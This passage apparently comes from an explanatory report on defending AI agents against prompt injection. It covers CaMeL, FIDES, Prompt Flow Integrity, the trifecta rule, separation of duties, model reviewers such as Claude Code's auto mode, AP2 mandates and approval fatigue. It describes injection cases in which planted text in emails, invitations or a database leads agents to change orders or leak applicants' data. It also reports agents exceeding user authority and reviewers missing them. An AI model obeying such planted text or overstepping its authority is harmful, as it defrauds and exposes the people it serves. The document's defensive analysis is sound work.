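In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. The programmer Simon Willison had suggested this idea in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. A "quarantined" model reads emails and other outside text but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the sources of each value, and can apply a policy before every call.

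The supplier's email can affect which branch of the program runs, for example by quoting a price low enough to order, but it cannot add a branch because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. This design is weak on some tasks where the plan depends on what an email contains. A worker might reasonably ask the assistant to "do whatever Ariel asks in her last message", but CaMeL's privileged model cannot write a program for that in advance.

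CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL has no language for stating rules about a whole run, including rules that something must eventually happen. A policy could stop the assistant from sending the agenda to a stranger, but could not state that Ariel must receive it.

#### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of information two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the information. When the assistant combines two pieces of information, the result is untrusted if either source was, and only people who could read both sources may read it.

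Suppose the worker, Ariel and Sam may read the agenda, and the worker and the supplier may read the quote. The label for a summary of both would be:

{worker, Ariel, Sam} ∩ {worker, supplier} = {worker}

The assistant could show the summary to the worker, but a confidentiality rule would stop it from sending the summary to Ariel without permission.

To keep the planning model trustworthy, FIDES stores untrusted information in variables and shows the model only their names. The toner order could then run as follows:

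1. The planning model reads the worker's request, which is trusted, and asks for the supplier's latest email.
2. The software labels the body of the email untrusted and stores it in a variable.
3. The planning model has a separate model, which has no tools, answer the question "Does this email offer one pack of toner for under $400?" The software accepts only "yes" or "no".
4. The planning model reads the answer, which is "yes".
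5. The separate model extracts the price, $360, which goes into another variable.
6. The planning model requests an order for one pack from the usual supplier, with the second variable as the total.
7. A policy engine checks the labels and allows the order, blocks it or asks the worker.

If the email also contains an instruction to order ten packs, that instruction may fool the separate model, but the model can pass on only a yes or no and a price. The planning model chose the quantity without reading the email. Costa and colleagues reason that a yes-or-no answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a company can let the planning model act on it.

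The labels show that the price came from an untrusted source, but not whether it is correct, so they would not reveal that an attacker had raised the quote to $399. The company would need another check, such as the signed values in PAuth. A stricter policy could require every detail of an order to come from a trusted source, but then the worker would have to approve the toner order anyway.

#### Prompt Flow Integrity

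*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) combines tracking with separate access tokens. A trusted agent plans the task using a token with the user's full permissions, while an untrusted agent reads outside text using a token with few or no permissions. The trusted agent receives the result as a reference such as `#DATA0` and reads the text itself only if the user approves.

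The software alerts the user when the trusted agent is about to use such a reference in an action that the untrusted agent could not perform. In the toner case, the untrusted agent would extract the price but could not order anything, so an order containing the price would trigger an alert. The alert shows the value and its source so the worker can notice an odd price.

Security depends heavily on what the company treats as trusted. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user trusts everything in their calendar, so the trusted agent reads calendar entries directly. The Gemini demonstrations show why that setting is risky. An instruction planted in an invitation would reach the agent with full permissions without triggering an alert. It would be safer to trust only events that the worker created.

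### How much protection, and at what cost

All three defenses have stopped nearly every attack in their tests. The tests differ, so the figures do not show which defense is best.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test of assistants under attack mentioned earlier, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran it with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's policies, so this reduction came from separating the plan from outside text.

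Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary assistant and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. The table shows how many tasks each design completed when there was no attack. The middle column gives results for an assistant with labels and policy checks but no hidden variables.

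| Kind of work | No defense | Labels and checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text clearly helps with office work, because otherwise one outside email makes everything the assistant does next untrusted, and the policy then blocks most actions. Even so, FIDES completed 16 percentage points fewer office tasks than the undefended assistant. Part of the gap comes from the model misusing the variables, which a better model can do less often. With o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were by design, such as refusing to make payments after reading instructions in an outside file.

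Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity on a version of AgentDojo that they had modified to include false information as well as planted instructions. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 81.4% of tasks against an ordinary assistant and in none with the defense. The defense also reduced the share of tasks completed from 81.4% to 61.9%, made the assistant take about 63% longer, and nearly doubled the amount of text it processed. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever the user received an alert, so the zero holds only if users refuse every harmful request. The assistant raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 if it had asked about every tool call.

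In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like these are unfair to the defenses. Many real assistants ask a person for approval before every consequential action. In the tests, an undefended assistant gets credit for finishing tasks that would normally need several approvals, while a defended one fails if it needs a single approval. When they counted approvals instead, basic tracking reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the number of completed tasks. A version that told the model about the labels and policies reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

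That version can also prompt the user to vouch for an untrusted text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but it gives the user's authority to every instruction in the email, including any planted one the user overlooks.

#### Gaps in the record

This kind of defense depends on accurate tracking. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by a step that did not run. Suppose a program sets a public note to "large budget" and changes it to "small budget" only if a confidential budget figure is below $10,000. Otherwise the change never runs, and CaMeL leaves the note labeled as public even though it now reveals that the budget is at least $10,000. FIDES deliberately leaves some indirect leaks of this sort untracked, because blocking them all would prevent too much ordinary work.

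Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL with machine-checked proofs that its tracking is sound within stated limits. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The leaks they found in CaMeL show that a claim of "provable security" covers only what was proved. Those leaks require a program of a particular form, so they are probably a smaller worry for an office than a mislabeled source.

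The gap is larger when one agent writes to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never showed that text to its planning model, but it pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

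The same could happen if a coordinating agent wrote "Order toner as described here" and pasted in the supplier's quote. The ordering agent would receive the supplier's words as if they came from the worker. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can never guarantee the safety of a group that uses any untrusted source. The 0.2% success rate is misleadingly reassuring because the standard attacks mostly did not target this weakness.

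The proposed solution sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. Attacks then succeeded 0.0% of the time. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### The rule against combining three things

A simpler approach is to prevent dangerous combinations of access. In June 2025, Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can follow an instruction planted in the untrusted content to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

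Meta published a similar guideline that October, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties, the third of which includes changing things as well as communicating. The guideline builds on a rule, also cited by Kim and colleagues, that web browser code should not combine untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege.

The rule is attractive because an administrator can apply it without predicting any particular attack. But an email assistant needs all three properties. A mailbox is private and full of outsiders' text, so an assistant that can read it already has two of them. Applied strictly, the rule would let the assistant summarize mail but never answer it. The elastic permissions described earlier have the same problem with the toner order.

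The remedy suggested there, which passes only the price to a separate session, also works for the wider request if the email to Ariel gets a session of its own:

| Session | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the quote and extract the price | yes | yes | no |
| Order the toner at that price | no | Only a number | yes |
| Send Ariel the agenda | yes | no | yes |

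This remedy would not work for a request like "Answer everyone who is waiting for a reply from me". Each answer depends on what an outsider wrote, may need private information, and goes back to that outsider.

Labels can handle some of these requests because they apply the rule to each message instead of to the assistant as a whole. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an assistant to handle unanswered mail. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of sales figures, and Marco has emailed to ask about the figures but is not entitled to see them. Once the assistant has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send Marco an answer without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the assistant could reply by itself. The same calculation would have kept Shane Mac's bank balance out of a channel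 that his colleagues could read.

Developers can already try this with FIDES, which Microsoft (2026) released in May as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a kit for building assistants. Microsoft has also built a prototype that attaches labels to MCP messages, but most MCP servers do not supply labels yet. Without them, the assistant's software has to rely on assumptions, such as that everything from a service requiring a login is private.

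An email assistant can do harm even when the labels are correct. Microsoft's sample policy for sending chat messages allows a message if the assistant has read nothing untrusted, or if every recipient is allowed to read everything that went into the message. Otherwise, the assistant must ask the user. If the same policy applied to email, the toner supplier could plant an instruction to reply "We accept the new price of $600 a pack." The supplier is allowed to read everything in that reply, so the assistant could send it without asking, and the company might then have to argue about whether it had agreed to pay.

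## Approval by a second party, and prompts people can use

A supplier who tricks an assistant into accepting $600 a pack succeeds because the assistant can commit the company by itself. Separation of privilege addresses this problem. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted an important action to require two keys where feasible, held by different people, organizations or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" would be enough. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command.

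Least privilege reduces a power, while separation of privilege divides it between parties. An assistant with a $400 spending limit can still place a bad $390 order on its own. If a manager must approve each order, the assistant can prepare a $40,000 order for printers but cannot complete the purchase alone. Dividing a power therefore suits cases where the job requires that power and no limit would make it harmless.

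In 1975, someone who wanted to require two users' agreement before a file could change generally had to write a program to guard the file. Many purchasing systems have an equivalent control built in, because they separate requesting goods from ordering them.

### Ordering, receiving and paying

Accountants divided purchasing among several people long before computers. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military policy is mostly meant to keep secrets, while companies care more about preventing fraud and error in their records. One of their two main remedies was separation of duty, which splits a process into steps and gives each step to a different person.

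In their example, four people share the work of a purchase. One authorizes the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice, and another authorizes payment once the earlier steps are complete. Someone who controlled all four steps could order from a fictitious company and pay it although nothing was delivered. The books would balance, so the fraud would be found only by checking them against the goods in the storeroom.

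An outsider could lead an assistant through the same fraud by email. The outsider would send a quote, then a delivery notice, then an invoice. An assistant with all four roles might order the toner, record its arrival, match the invoice and pay, without anyone at the company being dishonest. A safer division for the toner order would be:

| Step | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the order | The assistant | It has the worker's request and the quote |
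| Approve the order | The worker or a manager | They can judge whether the office needs toner at that price |
| Record the delivery | Whoever opens the box | The assistant knows only what it has read |
| Match the invoice to the order and delivery | Ordinary software | The task is to compare three records |
| Authorize payment | Someone in accounts | They neither ordered nor received the toner |

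The assistant could handle the invoice step instead if someone else had prepared the order. It is poorly suited to recording deliveries in any arrangement, because that step exists to check the records against what physically arrived. If the assistant relies on the supplier's delivery notice, the supplier is in effect certifying its own delivery.

Clark and Wilson also proposed that nobody who certifies a procedure for changing records should be allowed to run it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that places orders should not write the rules for approving them.

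A small office may not have four people available. Some access-control systems let one person hold two conflicting roles as long as they don't use both in the same session. The elastic scheme in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* is stricter because risky properties stay with the session. It still would not stop the toner fraud if the invoice arrived three weeks later and the assistant handled it in a new session. For purchases, the restriction should be tied to the order, so that whoever prepared it can never approve its payment.

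### When two keys are really one

A company that can't spare a manager for every toner order might use a second assistant as the approver. How much this helps depends on whether the two assistants make the same mistakes. For a bad order,

P(both approve) = P(A approves) × P(B approves, given that A did).

Suppose assistants A and B must both approve an order, and each approves 10% of bad orders. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of bad orders get through. If B runs the same model and reads the same email, whatever misled A will probably mislead B. B then approves nearly every bad order that A approved, so nearly 10% get through.

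Any of the three failures Saltzer and Schroeder list (accident, deception and breach of trust) can defeat two assistants at once, even when one must approve the other's actions. An accident such as a faulty update can affect two copies of the same model. A deceptive email can fool two different models that both read it. An administrator who can change both assistants' settings can defeat them with a single breach of trust.

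A better second approver would not read the email. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such an approver for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls so that text planted in them can't reach the reviewer.

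This avoids the main weakness of the judge models discussed earlier, but the reviewer still makes mistakes. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it allowed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

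Withholding tool results also keeps useful facts from the reviewer. In the toner case, it would have the request for "our usual supplier" and the order to account 4417, but no way to check whether they matched. The company could fix this by giving the reviewer the list of approved suppliers directly. The reviewer and the agent would still be models from the same company, so they might miss some of the same problems.

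### Signed purchase mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses the buyer's digital signature as evidence that an assistant may make a purchase. The signed permission is called a mandate. AP2 works within a wider purchasing standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which calls for two mandates. One covers the terms of the sale and protects the seller, and the other covers the payment and protects the buyer's funds.

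The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, assigns the checks to different parties. If the office pays for its toner by card, a purchase with the worker present would run roughly as follows:

1. The supplier's system sends the assistant a signed checkout for one pack of toner at $360.
2. The assistant drafts the two mandates. Each contains a fingerprint computed from the checkout, so a change to the price or quantity would break the match.
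3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model may control, shows the worker the purchase. The worker signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the card details verifies the payment mandate and releases a credential for this payment.
5. The supplier verifies that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it issued, and the payment goes through.

Ordinary code has to perform these checks, even if the supplier uses a language model to talk to customers, so a planted instruction that changed the order to ten packs after the worker signed would fail. The mandates and receipts also provide evidence in a dispute, although AP2 leaves the dispute process to others.

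The worker can instead sign limits in advance and let the assistant finish the purchase alone. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, which include permitted sellers, a price range and a total budget. The assistant signs the final purchase with its own key, and the seller and the payment companies check it against the limits. Under PAuth, the supplier would see the $400 ceiling. Under AP2, the ceiling can stay in the payment mandate, so the supplier need not see it, although the supplier's payment processor might.

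An advance mandate is closer to a narrow permission than to a second approval, because the worker signs it before the assistant has chosen exactly what to buy. If the assistant picks toner for the wrong printer at $399, the purchase may still satisfy every limit in the mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two safeguards against misunderstandings: the assistant must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and an unsure seller can require the user to return and confirm.

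Three features weaken AP2 as a way to get a second party's approval. The assistant drafts the mandates, so a misled assistant could name the wrong supplier, and the worker would have to notice. One company may also fill several or all of the roles, so the assistant, the trusted screen and the card details could all depend on the same firm. Finally, AP2 relies on the assistant not to reuse an advance mandate, even though it treats an assistant run by a language model as a potential attacker. A careful payment company would keep its own record of used mandates.

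#### Where the protocol stands

AP2 was still at version 0.2 in late August 2026. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. Google also donated Verifiable Intent, a compatible standard it developed with Mastercard for logging what users authorized. The FIDO Alliance is using both as a starting point for its own specifications. In September, its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the work ahead included letting sellers and banks verify that an agent is acting for a particular person.

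EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a payment register and look up what the consumer had authorized. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

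Under the August version of UCP, AP2 applies only if both the seller and the assistant's platform support it, so an office can't assume that its toner supplier will accept a mandate. AP2 also fits a purchase paid at checkout better than a purchase order that the company pays on invoice a month later. For now, most offices will have to rely on approvals in their purchasing system or on a prompt to the worker.

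### The 93% figure

A prompt makes the worker the second party who must approve an action, but this works only if the worker reads the prompt. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, the coding agent mentioned earlier, approved 93% of permission prompts. It cites this as evidence of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But Anthropic's post does not include the number of requests that were dangerous.

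Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a higher figure, 97%, and added an experiment that tested attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Auto mode reviewed the same commands.

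| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much stronger evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands.

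The table also shows that requiring these testers' approval in addition to auto mode's would have added little protection. The testers caught 6, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Requiring both approvals would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

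The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic was also defending an upcoming change to its own product, which would make auto mode the default for most plans. The exact percentages may not carry over to an office worker who sees three prompts a day, but the decline over a long session probably applies to anyone who has to approve dozens of routine actions.

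Prompts can also lead users to grant broader permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. If a company replaces one broad permission with many narrow requests, users who tire of the prompts may create a broad permission themselves.

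### What Android's permission screens taught

Phone makers had similar problems more than a decade ago. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

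People still had preferences. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Primal Wijesekera and colleagues recorded what apps did on 36 people's phones and then asked the owners about particular accesses. At least 80% would have preferred to prevent at least one access, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the accesses. From 2015, Android asked for sensitive permissions while the app was in use, when the user could often see the reason.

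These results fit the principle of psychological acceptability. Saltzer and Schroeder, who proposed it, expected people to make mistakes whenever they had to translate their idea of what they wanted to protect into a very different language. An office worker thinks about whether Ariel should get the agenda, and has to translate that to answer a prompt about `gmail.send`.

Claude Code's figures support the same conclusion. Users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Many of the plan rejections may have been about quality rather than safety, but they show that people do object when a prompt describes the work in terms they care about.

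### Fewer prompts, with better information

A company can ask for confirmation only before actions that affect other people or cost money. The toner request involves about six calls, and three of them would need confirmation: the invitation, the email to Ariel and the order. Google takes this approach, and its servers return a prompt before sensitive actions. The prompts also apply when an administrator has authorized software to act for employees across the company without each of them signing in, so a company that runs such an assistant overnight needs to decide who will answer them.

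Google's guide also advises users to carefully review every action their assistant takes. The experiment with the coding testers suggests that few people could do this for long. It is more realistic to expect users to carefully review one order a week.

A useful prompt would show the worker the supplier, the item, the quantity and the total, and perhaps what the office paid last time. "Allow the assistant to complete your purchase?" omits these details. Ordinary software should take them from the tool call, because a misled model could describe a $3,600 order as routine. The prompt should also appear in a window that the model cannot write to or imitate, as AP2 requires of its trusted surface.

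For rare and expensive actions, the prompt could require more than a click. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes the "prescript", a rule people must follow before they get access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Having the worker type the amount of any order above $5,000 would serve this purpose, because it is hard to type a number without noticing it.

Under the elastic scheme discussed earlier, an assistant that runs out of budget sends its owner one batched request instead of a series of prompts. This reduces interruptions, but the owner could more easily miss a dangerous item in a long list, so a payment should probably get its own prompt.

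### Permission through the user's own action

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed avoiding many prompts by letting an action the user takes anyway also grant the permission. For example, a photo app contains a camera button that belongs to the operating system. When the user presses it to take a picture, the system gives the app access to the camera. The app can place the button on its screen but cannot press it or disguise it.

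Google's file picker works in a similar way, since choosing the agenda also gives the assistant access to that file. The worker could set up the rest of the request with the same kind of action:

- Choosing Ariel from the company's address book would permit one email and one invitation to Ariel.
- Choosing a supplier from the purchasing department's list would permit an order from that supplier.
- Entering $400 in a price field would set the limit that the purchasing system enforces.

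These choices would also resolve most of the ambiguities described earlier, because "the agenda" would refer to a particular file and "our usual supplier" to a particular account. The worker makes these choices at the start, before the assistant has read any outside text.

Roesner and colleagues designed this approach for people who operate their apps directly, but people use an assistant partly so that they don't have to find the file or look up the supplier. It also can't cover needs that arise during the task, such as a second supplier when the first is out of stock. An assistant that controls the worker's browser could also press the buttons itself. To prevent this, the system would have to distinguish the worker's clicks from the assistant's, which an ordinary website may be unable to do.

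### What a confirmation costs

The main objection to these confirmations is that each one gives the user back some of the work they wanted to hand over. An assistant that stops at every step may save no time, and one that waits overnight for an answer may finish no sooner than the user would have.

One reply is to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, q the chance that the worker catches it, and c the cost of interrupting the worker. A prompt is worthwhile if

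q × p × L > c.

Suppose one order in a thousand is wrong and a wrong order costs $3,600. If the worker catches 13.6% of wrong orders, as the coding testers did with dangerous commands, each prompt saves 49 cents on average. If the worker earns $40 an hour and spends ten seconds on each prompt, that time costs 11 cents, so the prompt is worthwhile. If only one order in ten thousand is wrong, the prompt saves about 5 cents, which is less than it costs.

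By the same calculation, if frequent prompts for harmless actions reduce q from 13.6% to 5%, the prompt before the order saves 18 cents instead of 49. A company that adds a prompt for every calendar lookup therefore weakens its protection against bad purchases and wastes the worker's time.

Another option is to ask for approval at the start of the task. An advance mandate does this for payments, and PAuth does it for whole tasks by replacing step-by-step approval with a check against the user's original request. The worker confirms once and can then leave, but the company must accept mistakes that fall within the approved limits.

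A company can also let a model handle most approvals, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes than others, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An office might similarly let a model review invitations and routine replies while a person approves new suppliers and large orders.

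Many people would not mind confirming payments. PYMNTS reports that 56% of consumers would let AI agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorize payments. The assistant can still do most of the work before asking for approval, such as finding toner, checking the price and filling in the order.
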